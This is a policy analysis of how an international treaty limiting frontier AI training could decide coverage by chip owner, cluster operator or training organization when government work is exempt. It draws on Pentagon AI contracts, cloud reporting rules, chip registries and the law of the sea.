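There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch in a classified region. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because the work would be secret. But there are also practical reasons to doubt that it has happened. Most training data is not secret, commercial clusters are larger, and an agency can bring in a finished model far more cheaply than it can train one. Those reasons would weaken if Amazon's plan gave agencies clusters of 50,000 chips or more. A treaty that limited commercial training but exempted classified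 regions would give developers and governments a new reason to train there.

Models for classified work can also be trained on ordinary commercial clusters. Anthropic said in its 2026 complaint against the government that it had developed Claude models to help the Defense Department protect national security. It announced a set of these models, called Claude Gov, in June 2025. Anthropic hasn't said where it trained them, but it would have had little need for a classified region unless the training data was classified.

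### The 2026 agreements

The Pentagon's deals with AI developers began as research contracts. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Contract papers described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions.

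The papers also mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That could mean fine-tuning, or that the companies would use what they learned to improve their next commercial models. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend the deals to its classified networks and have models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from defense work. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems at the end of February.

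On May 1 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Some make models, some mainly run data centers, and Google does both. DefenseScoop couldn't determine which of them were already authorized to work at those levels.

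In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Claude to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, users of Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting and intelligence system, had tried ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The developer of the models used in a classified region can therefore change within months while the owner and operator of the machines stay the same. But a model isn't automatically available in every company's region. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

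Most of the contract terms are not public. In its July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on use. There is also opposition inside the companies. More than 600 Google employees urged their chief executive not to allow classified use of the company's AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, but Google still signed a deal.

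### Who controls the model

The developers have given very different accounts of how much control they keep. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it retains "full discretion" over its safety systems. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and it runs and can update classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the military, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The department agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

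Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no way to see how the Pentagon was using it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked outside court whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he didn't know.

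Both companies had reasons to give the accounts they did. OpenAI was defending an unpopular deal and wanted to show that it could enforce its limits, while Anthropic was trying to show that it couldn't sabotage military systems. The accounts may also reflect a real difference, since the companies reached the classified networks by different routes and under different contracts.

In September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A judge in California had ruled the other way that summer on a separate designation. Anthropic's position and the court's are partly compatible, because a developer can lose all control over the copy that the government holds and still decide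 how the next version will behave. The Pentagon can test that version and decline to install it.

The Pentagon has tried to influence the training too. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. If a developer trained such a version at the Pentagon's request, it would be hard to say which of them was the training organization.

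Training on classified data would make this harder still. Under the plan reported in March, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. It is unclear from the reports who would own the resulting model. If the model's parameters contained secrets, the government would almost certainly classify the parameters, and the developer could not use them in its commercial business even if it owned the model.

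Once an agency has a copy of an open-weight model, it can fine-tune the model without the developer's help or knowledge, and the agency is then clearly the training organization. Michael told CNBC in May that the Pentagon was adding open-source suppliers alongside the proprietary ones.

### What the operator can see

AWS doesn't explain on its public page how much of a classified customer's work its staff can see, but its commercial cloud gives some idea. An operator has to know which servers each customer has, and for how long, to bill customers and plan capacity. It can also measure power use and network traffic, but it doesn't need to see the data. AWS designed its current servers so that its staff have no way to log in to them or read a customer's memory, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed that design in 2023. The classified regions probably use the same design.

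Records of this kind would still be useful to a treaty body. If AWS knew that an agency had used 8,000 H100s for 30 days, it could calculate that the agency had performed at most about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without knowing anything about the model. It couldn't be sure, however, that the agency had used the chips for training. Weeks of steady, heavy use of closely connected chips would suggest training, but processing a huge archive of images with a finished model might produce a similar pattern.

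The operator sees more when an agency uses a managed service than when it rents bare servers and installs its own software. With SageMaker, for example, Amazon's software starts the training job and assigns the chips, so it records the job's size and length.

Staff of a classified region may not be free to share what they learn there. Even the number of chips can be secret, and in that case a cleared technician can't give it to an uncleared lawyer at headquarters who is preparing a treaty declaration. A cloud company could therefore hold records that a treaty body needs but that most of the company's executives have no right to read. The government would have to agree to release the records, and it would also be the customer whose training they describe.

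## The case for letting coverage follow the owner of the hardware

If a treaty exempts government work and coverage follows the owner of the hardware, the AI chips that a state owns are exempt and all others are covered. No published AI treaty proposal appears to argue for this rule outright, so the case for it has to come from how states already treat their own property, especially their ships.

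The main advantage of this rule is that chip ownership is usually documented. A buyer gets an invoice, enters the chips in its accounts and may pledge them to a lender, who will want proof of ownership. These records don't show what the chips compute, so a defence ministry could use a bill of sale to prove that its cluster was exempt without giving anyone access to its data or job logs. Ownership also changes less often than use. A scheduler can reassign chips in seconds, while selling 20,000 of them involves lawyers and lenders and probably takes weeks. Outsiders also already know who owns most of the world's frontier chips.

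### A register of chips and owners

Scher and Thiergart describe a registry that would put these records in one place. Chip owners or data center operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are. After a sale, someone would have to update the entry with the new owner and location.

They rate the registry's feasibility as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think governments could have one in under a year. The rating also assumes political will comparable to the US response to 9/11, which they call a very optimistic assumption, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The rating is some evidence that a registry needs no new technology, but it isn't a forecast that states will build one.

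New chips would be easier to register than those already in use, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a registry. The non-profit register proposed in *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* would also record when chips are rented or destroyed. For the millions of chips already in use, a regulator would have to start from owners' declarations and sellers' files.

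Inspectors could then check the register against the racks. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a site and the operator has secretly moved 500 of them. An inspector who looks for 60 chips picked at random from the register has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

But this tests only the location entry. Nothing about a chip shows who owns it, so an inspector would have to check the ownership entry against invoices and loan agreements, which the parties to the sale wrote. Matching chips to entries is also difficult. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand deliberate cheating, and estimate that more secure identifiers would take one to three years.

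A register also misses any chip that nobody enters, and the owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to register them. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Most people who want registers do not propose an owner rule. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty under which states would report the existence, locations, specifications and unique identifiers of their AI chips. The register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would list much the same information, plus the links between chips. Neither list includes the owner. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a closely related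 draft treaty, explains that governments could gather chips into monitored sites without taking ownership of them. Scher and Thiergart likewise think centralizing chips helps because of where the chips end up, regardless of who owns or uses them.

The US Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, has a similar emphasis. According to Congress Docket's summary, it would let the Commerce Department verify the ownership and location of exported chips. The main requirement in the bill's text, however, is to fit chips with a way to verify their location. One option in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let an American company comply by certifying that it kept "control and operation" of the chips, which is a test of who runs them.

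The chip industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites a congressman who said that NVIDIA, a member of the association, had told him that tracking was feasible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that by mid-November Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense act and expected a final text in December.

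### Immunity for state property

The legal argument for an owner rule is stronger than the administrative one. Courts in one country generally can't try another state or seize its property. The United Nations adopted a convention on this immunity in 2004, and Article 5 extends it to a state "and its property". The convention needs 30 ratifications to take effect and is not in force, according to the United Nations treaty record. But its preamble describes the immunity as a generally accepted principle of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

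A court can sometimes seize a foreign state's property to enforce a judgment if the property is in commercial use, but Article 21 of the UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property says that property "of a military character" does not count as commercial. If a defence ministry kept its own chips in an allied country, that country's courts would therefore have little power over them. Governments might see a treaty rule based on ownership as a boundary they already respect, and might ratify it more readily than a new kind of boundary.

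This argument explains why a government might want its chips exempt, but it doesn't show that a treaty has to exempt them. Immunity protects a state from foreign courts but doesn't release it from its promises. Article 7 lets a state give up that immunity by international agreement, and a state can consent to inspection in the same way.

The 2004 convention treats agencies and other bodies as part of the state only to the extent that they are entitled to exercise sovereign authority and are actually doing so. A telecom company that rents chips to start-ups would probably fail that test, even if the state controls it.

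### What the law of the sea requires

Ships are the closest precedent, because states have long had to decide which vessels foreign officials may board. The main rules are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (reproduced on the treaty portal InforMEA), which has 172 parties, according to the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The United States is not a party, though it accepts most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law.

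| Article | Ships | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Warships and other government ships | For ships other than warships, operation for non-commercial purposes | Preserves their immunities in another state's territorial sea, with some exceptions |
| 95 | Warships | Armed forces' ship, with military command and crew | Complete immunity on the high seas from every state except the flag state |
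| 96 | Other state ships | The state owns or operates the ship and uses it only on government non-commercial service | Same immunity as a warship |
| 236 | Warships, naval auxiliaries and other state vessels or aircraft | For the other vessels and aircraft, state ownership or operation, and present use | The convention's environmental rules don't apply directly |

Ownership alone is not enough under any of these articles. Article 29 requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, but also to have outward markings, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A container ship owned by a navy but run by a merchant crew would not be a warship.

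Other government ships qualify for immunity if a state owns or operates them, but they lose it if the state uses them for trade. If drafters applied the same test to clusters, Lux would fail it even if the Energy Department turned out to own every chip, because Oak Ridge offers half the machine's hours to paying partners. Article 236 goes further by basing the exemption on a vessel's use "for the time being", so the same ship can be exempt one month and covered the next.

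The articles also differ in what they exempt a ship from. Articles 95 and 96 bar other states' officers from the ship, but the flag state keeps its duties under the convention. If a warship breaks the rules in another country's coastal waters and causes damage there, Article 31 makes the flag state responsible. Article 236 exempts ships from a set of rules, but the state must still make its ships follow them as far as is reasonable and practicable.

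This gives drafters two different models for AI. A clause like Article 96 would keep inspectors out of a state's own cluster but leave the state bound by the limit on training. A clause like Article 236 would exempt the state from the limit and leave only a promise to respect it where practicable. The first is much safer to copy, although other states would need a way to check compliance from outside.

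Some governments once wanted a ship's immunity to depend only on who owned it. When Czechoslovakia joined the 1958 convention on the high seas, it declared that even government ships in commercial use had complete immunity there. The legal database i-law includes this reservation and a similar one from Soviet Byelorussia. According to another i-law entry, Bulgaria took the same position on government ships in foreign waters, and Australia objected to an East German reservation on that subject. The countries that wanted this rule had state-owned merchant fleets, so it would have given their ordinary trade immunity.

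That view did not prevail. i-law's *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules* records that states had already agreed in Brussels in 1926 to treat state-owned merchant ships much like private ones, in a convention that took effect in 1937. The 1982 convention kept the commercial-use limit. An owner rule for AI would reopen the dispute, this time over state-owned cloud companies.

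Ships are also easier to classify from outside than computing clusters. A warship carries markings that another navy can see, while a military cluster can look exactly like a commercial one. The 2004 immunity convention lets a state submit a signed certificate as evidence in court that its ship is on government service. That may be enough for a dispute over cargo, but it would be much less reassuring to a rival who suspects the state of training a forbidden model.

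### Selling the chips and renting them back

The hardest objection to an owner rule is that hardware can change owners and keep doing the same work. In a sale and lease-back, for example, an owner sells an asset and immediately rents it back. Airlines do this with aircraft to raise cash.

In the hypothetical cluster on ministry land, all 20,000 chips would start out covered because an investment fund owns them. If the ministry then borrowed $500 million, bought the chips and leased them back to the fund for five years at a rent that repaid the loan, the fund would still supply the same cloud company, which would have the same tenants.

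Once the registry records the sale, all 20,000 chips are exempt, even though none of them has moved. The AI developer that rents 14,000 of them may not know about the sale. At peak speed, those 14,000 chips could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over eight days. The ministry's net spending is almost zero, so a government could cheaply shelter a favored developer this way.

AI companies already separate ownership of chips from their use for ordinary financial reasons. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that xAI was arranging about $20 billion in financing through a separate company that would buy NVIDIA chips and rent them to xAI. Shipowners do something similar with bareboat charters. In a treaty definition that vLex reproduces, the customer gets "complete possession and control" of the ship for a set period and appoints its crew, so the owner keeps little beyond the title. The law of the sea can handle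 this because immunity covers ships that a state either owns or operates, and commercial use ends it in both cases. A rule based only on ownership has neither provision.

Letting coverage follow ownership would give odd results even if nobody cheated. The treaty would cover intelligence agencies' most sensitive work on Amazon's chips but exempt the commercial models that start-ups train on South Korea's state-owned chips.

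Joint ventures are another problem for an ownership rule. If a ministry and a chipmaker set up a company to buy a cluster, the company owns the cluster and the partners own only shares in the company. Treating the cluster as government property would exempt the chipmaker's half from the treaty, while treating it as private property would bring the ministry's half under it. The partners could also divide the shares to influence whether the treaty applies.

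### Looking behind the title

The best reply is to test beneficial ownership, meaning who gains and loses from the chips, whoever is named as owner on the bill of sale. Accountants already make a similar judgment under international rules. A company that sells an asset but keeps the right to buy it back usually hasn't made a sale, so the asset stays in its accounts and the money counts as a loan. By the same reasoning, a treaty body could disregard the ministry's purchase if the fund kept the profits, bore the risk of falling chip prices and could take the chips back at the end.

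For joint ventures, drafters could require a minimum public share. At 51%, a cluster could be exempt even if private partners owned nearly half of it. A 90% threshold would limit private partners to a tenth, but a ministry with a 15% private partner would then lose the exemption that protects its real secrets. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count government shares in the parent of a company that owns chips. The US government took about a tenth of Intel in 2025, and the Pentagon has bought stakes in private suppliers. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate panel sought an oversight board and other limits on such investments in June 2026. If the threshold were low, a minority investment made for industrial policy could exempt a cluster from the treaty.

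Drafters could also stop owners from changing coverage during a training run. Under Article 92 of the law of the sea convention, a ship can't change its flag during a voyage without a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. A chip treaty could be stricter and require that any run begun on covered chips stay covered until it ends. The draft superintelligence agreement would require at least 14 days' notice before chips move. A similar rule for sales would give inspectors time to read the contract, but a developer could still arrange the sale first and start the run afterwards.

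These repairs are worth making because they would catch sham sales, but they would not help when a government really owns the chips and lets companies train on them. EuroHPC's JUPITER would pass any test of beneficial ownership and meet any minimum public share, and a start-up could still use it to train a commercial model.

The repairs also remove much of the rule's original advantage, which is that a bill of sale is short and reveals little. To establish who benefits from a cluster, inspectors would need its leases, loan terms and profit-sharing agreements, and a defence ministry might guard those almost as closely as its job logs. If drafters then borrowed the law of the sea's other condition and exempted only state chips on government non-commercial service, a commercial developer could no longer avoid coverage by selling its chips to a state and leasing them back. But inspectors would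 have to find out what the chips were being used for, which the owner rule was meant to avoid.

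## The case for letting coverage follow the operator

An operator's billing records show at least who used which chips and for how long, while an owner's bill of sale has no information about what the cluster does. If a treaty based coverage on who operates a cluster and exempted government work, it would cover the clusters that companies run and exempt those that government bodies run themselves, regardless of who owns the chips.

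The rule would also still apply after the sale and lease-back that gets around an owner rule, because the cloud company would keep running the cluster after a ministry bought the chips. To gain an exemption, the ministry would have to take over access, maintenance and scheduling, which is much harder than signing a loan agreement.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI through operators, which it calls compute providers. It compares them to banks, which have to identify their customers and keep records, and to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding. Operators could likewise secure AI systems, keep records, check customers' claims and cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal is mainly about domestic regulation, and operators' duties would supplement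 developers' duties rather than replace them. It therefore supports giving operators duties under a treaty, but doesn't show that a cluster should be exempt because of who operates it.

If coverage followed the operator, a regulator would have few companies to deal with, because only a small number have enough chips for a frontier training run. Each operator has only a few customers who rent on that scale, so it could investigate them closely, as banks do with risky clients, and find out who ultimately controls them.

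The operator can also act on what it finds. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export controls on physical chips can govern where they first go but give no direct control over later resale. A cloud company, however, can restrict access by country for as long as it runs the machines.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks like those banks carry out. Operators would keep records on customers above a threshold of computing power and report high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the scheme covered frontier developers but not most other customers.

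### What an operator can learn without reading a customer's data

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Before any work starts, the operator knows the number and type of chips and how they are connected. This is informative because few customers need tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for anything except large-scale training, and because the network layout limits the size of a single run.

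The billing records also show how long the customer used the chips. Multiplying 20,000 chips by 10¹⁵ operations per second and by the 5.2 million seconds in 60 days gives about 10²⁶ FLOP, the most the customer could have performed. At a third of peak speed, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still over three times the EU's threshold. The operator creates these records itself, so the customer would find them very difficult or impossible to falsify.

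An operator can also use the same arithmetic to clear a customer. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on them, so the operator can rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips without knowing anything about the customer's work.

Network traffic helps to show what kind of work a cluster was doing. During training, chips exchange intermediate results in regular patterns, while little data enters or leaves the cluster. A cluster that answers questions from the public would have a steady flow of requests and replies. Traffic to other sites can indicate whether chips elsewhere took part in the same run.

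Power records show whether the customer used the chips or left them idle. They are less useful for measuring how much computation the chips did, because power use doesn't rise in proportion to computation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that measurements of a whole site's energy use may reveal only large violations. An operator can measure the power use of individual servers, and some also record how busy each chip's cores are, which gives a much better estimate of computation.

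If a customer used the cluster heavily for weeks and the traffic patterns matched those of training, the operator could ask the customer to explain. If the customer said it had trained several small models rather than one large one, the operator could check that against its records and report any mismatch to the regulator.

Operators already collect much of this information. Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, who said operators often use such measurements to improve their services. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so accuracy may be lower in a commercial data center. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer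 to the government.

An operator generally can't tell which data a customer used or which safety tests it ran without seeing the customer's code or data. Requiring operators to look would be much more intrusive. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that forcing access to encrypted user data would raise problems under the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution. Some newer chips can certify a fact about a job while keeping the rest secret, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this method for checking training in commercial use.

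### Disguising or splitting a run

A customer could disguise training by using less efficient software or leaving some of the chips' capacity idle. The job would then take longer or need more chips. On a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the extra cost might deter a company, though perhaps not a government that wanted the model badly.

Splitting the run is a more serious problem. A developer could rent 20,000 H100s from one operator for five days, perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save the model's parameters and continue with another operator. Neither operator would see a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that operators also watch the rate of computing. If operators had to report anyone using 20,000 chips at once, both would report this developer, however short the rental.

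They also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting impractical. If the threshold is just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten operators. But this argument works only for a large jump in compute, because a developer who wanted to exceed the threshold by half would need only two operators. To detect that, operators or a regulator would have to combine records from several companies, which raises problems of confidentiality and competition law.

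### What the United States has tried

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports from both companies with large clusters and developers of large models. A company that owned or was developing a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The computing threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, so some clusters that could train frontier models would have fallen below it. Developers had to report their large training runs, how they protected the models' parameters and the results of safety tests.

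The order also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Domestic developers would report on themselves, and the order didn't specify how anyone would check their reports. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to keep records on domestic developers too, so that the government could compare those records with the developers' reports.

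The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, issued in January 2024, would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It would also have required reports of large AI training. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a company would have had to report a transaction with a foreign person if it knew that the transaction could lead to a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Critics said the identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, would harm privacy and would put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. Much of that criticism was about checking every foreign customer, which a treaty on large training runs would not need to require.

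Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the legal basis for the duties on cluster holders and developers. The cloud proposal kept some legal support because it also rested on an order from the last days of Trump's first term, but Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, expands voluntary oversight of models but does not require licensing.

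The rule that now puts the most pressure on operators is an export control. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that its export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, data centers could therefore give customers remote access to chips that could not be shipped to those customers' countries without a license.

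The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, narrowed that position. It requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if the sender knows the center will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. If a center starts serving such a company after the chips arrive, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license.

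Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the cluster size in Biden's order. The rule also adds together the performance of data centers that are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among an operator's sites.

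The new rule is evidence that a government thinks overseas data centers can identify their large customers and track how much computing power each one gets. The data centers would also need to know something about the work, because the rule exempts systems that online stores and social networks use to recommend products or posts. But the rule was only weeks old in early December 2026, and data centers already serving the restricted companies had 90 days to obtain a license. It also relies on American control over the supply of chips. A treaty body would have no such leverage unless chip-producing states used theirs on its behalf.

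None of this gives the United States a general system for reporting training. The November rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, and a data center can comply without reporting a training run. The rule's main restriction does not cover an American developer renting from an American cloud company.

### Contractors that can't disclose what they run

The first difficulty with an operator rule is that governments often hire contractors to run their machines, as at Oak Ridge and in Amazon's classified regions. These contractors may have detailed records but no authority to show them to a treaty body, and an employee who reported a secret chip count could be committing a crime.

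Drafters would also have to decide whether these contractors count as government. If they don't, the treaty would cover secret work at a contractor-operated weapons laboratory but exempt the same work in a cluster run by a ministry's own staff. If all of them do, a company could exempt its cluster by running it under a government contract. Drafters could try to separate contractors that run the state's own equipment from companies that sell computing as a service, but the most obvious test is who owns the chips, which brings back the problems of the owner rule.

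The best answer to the secrecy problem is to put the duty on the state. Each member would have to authorize its contractors, before they start work, to disclose a short list of facts, such as the number of chips and the hours each customer used. The state couldn't then cite its own secrecy laws, because under the general law of treaties a state can't use domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. To give governments a reason to release records, the treaty could also count any unreported hours as training at peak speed. If a government withheld a month's records for 8,000 H100s, that month would count as about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

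This would probably be enough for a machine like Lux, where outside customers can buy half the hours and the Energy Department has little reason to hide how many each one used. It is much weaker for secret work. An operator's report is valuable mainly because it comes from someone other than the organization doing the training, but a contractor doing secret work would have little independence from the government. The government would be its customer and control its security clearances, so contradicting the government's account would put its business at risk. The duty would allow the contractor to report, but other states would still need a way to check what it told them, most obviously inspection.

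### Customers that rent whole servers

The other difficulty is that operators can see less of what some customers do. In ordinary cloud computing, the operator's software runs underneath the customer's and can measure what the server is doing. A customer who rents "bare metal" gets the whole server and is responsible for all the software on it. The operator may then be unable to measure how busy the chips are, which would make it harder to tell training from other heavy computing.

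This objection is weaker than it appears. Heim and colleagues note that the operator keeps control of the network even when it rents out bare metal. It also knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, and can measure their power use. For the customer with 20,000 H100s, the ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would be the same. The operator couldn't prove that the customer had trained a model, but it would have ample reason to ask the customer about it.

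A customer could go further and lease an entire cluster, then install its own network controls and job scheduler. The cloud company would still own the cluster but have little role in running it. One remedy is to place the reporting duty on whoever controls scheduling, so that a company could not avoid the duty by calling itself a tenant in the contract.

Scheduling can happen at two levels, however. A cloud company may assign 500 servers to a developer, whose own software then divides them among jobs. Only the developer knows whether those jobs are parts of one training run. The treaty would therefore need the cloud company to declare the servers and hours it supplied, and the developer to declare the jobs it ran. The totals should match, so a developer that left out a large run would have to account for the missing hours.

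That check fails when no separate company controls any of the records because the developer runs the whole cluster, as Google does in its own data centers. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and its operator have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports when they are the same firm or close partners. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and direct inspections. Putting the duty on whoever controls scheduling would still identify someone to hold responsible in these cases, but the treaty would depend on the developer's own account of its training, as it would if coverage followed the training organization.

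## The case for letting coverage follow the organization that trains the model

A developer that splits a training run between two cloud companies can hide the run's full size from both, but the developer knows the total. If coverage followed the training organization, that developer would have to meet the treaty's duties for the whole run, whichever clusters it used. With an exemption for government work, the treaty would cover the models that companies train but not those that government bodies train, regardless of who owns or runs the chips.

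The training organization also makes most of the decisions that a treaty's drafters would want to influence. It chooses the data, the size of the model and the length of the run, and it decides when to pause for tests and who may copy the parameters. A cluster's owner or operator can refuse to supply chips, but it can't remove dangerous material from a customer's training data or test a half-trained model. A treaty that required either step would have to put the duty on the training organization.

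Developers can also give the earliest warning. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, tells them to estimate their training compute before a large run starts, since they have to plan the run and reserve chips in advance anyway. A developer that expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. A cloud company could give the same warning only if the customer had booked the entire run with it.

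Coverage would also stay the same when a developer changed machines, as when a South Korean team moved from rented chips to state-owned ones.

### Entity-based regulation

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Its sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law would cover all of that developer's risky activities, including how it trains, tests, stores and deploys its models.

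Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has more computing power to answer a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat work after a failed run. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the technology, and think legislators would find companies and budgets easier to follow.

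Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might have one model that is a highly capable agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulating drugs one product at a time makes more sense.

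An entity-based law also wouldn't need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly modify and combine models, and it is hard to say which changes should require a new report. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models.

A company might try to avoid the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, for example by treating banks under common control as one. They think an attempt would be obvious because there are only five to ten American firms at the frontier. But if dangerous capabilities spread widely among smaller developers, entity-based regulation would miss many of the organizations that had them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

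The proposal is for American law and addresses which developers to regulate, not whether governments should be exempt. Much of its reasoning counts against an exemption, because a defense ministry can lose an algorithm to a spy or employ a saboteur just as a company can.

The spending test also works badly on shared clusters, because governments often give computing time away or subsidize it. At $2 per chip-hour, Sarvam's award in India would be worth about $36 million, far below $1 billion, but could be enough for a training run above the EU's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid that would suit a treaty better. The law would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model above a set amount of compute, and would then cover all of that developer's risky activities.

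### The EU's "provider"

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the chips or where they are, and a company based outside the EU can be a provider.

An organization can do the technical work on a model without being its provider. In one of the Commission's examples, actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, and A puts it on the market. A is the provider, even if B's engineers did all the training.

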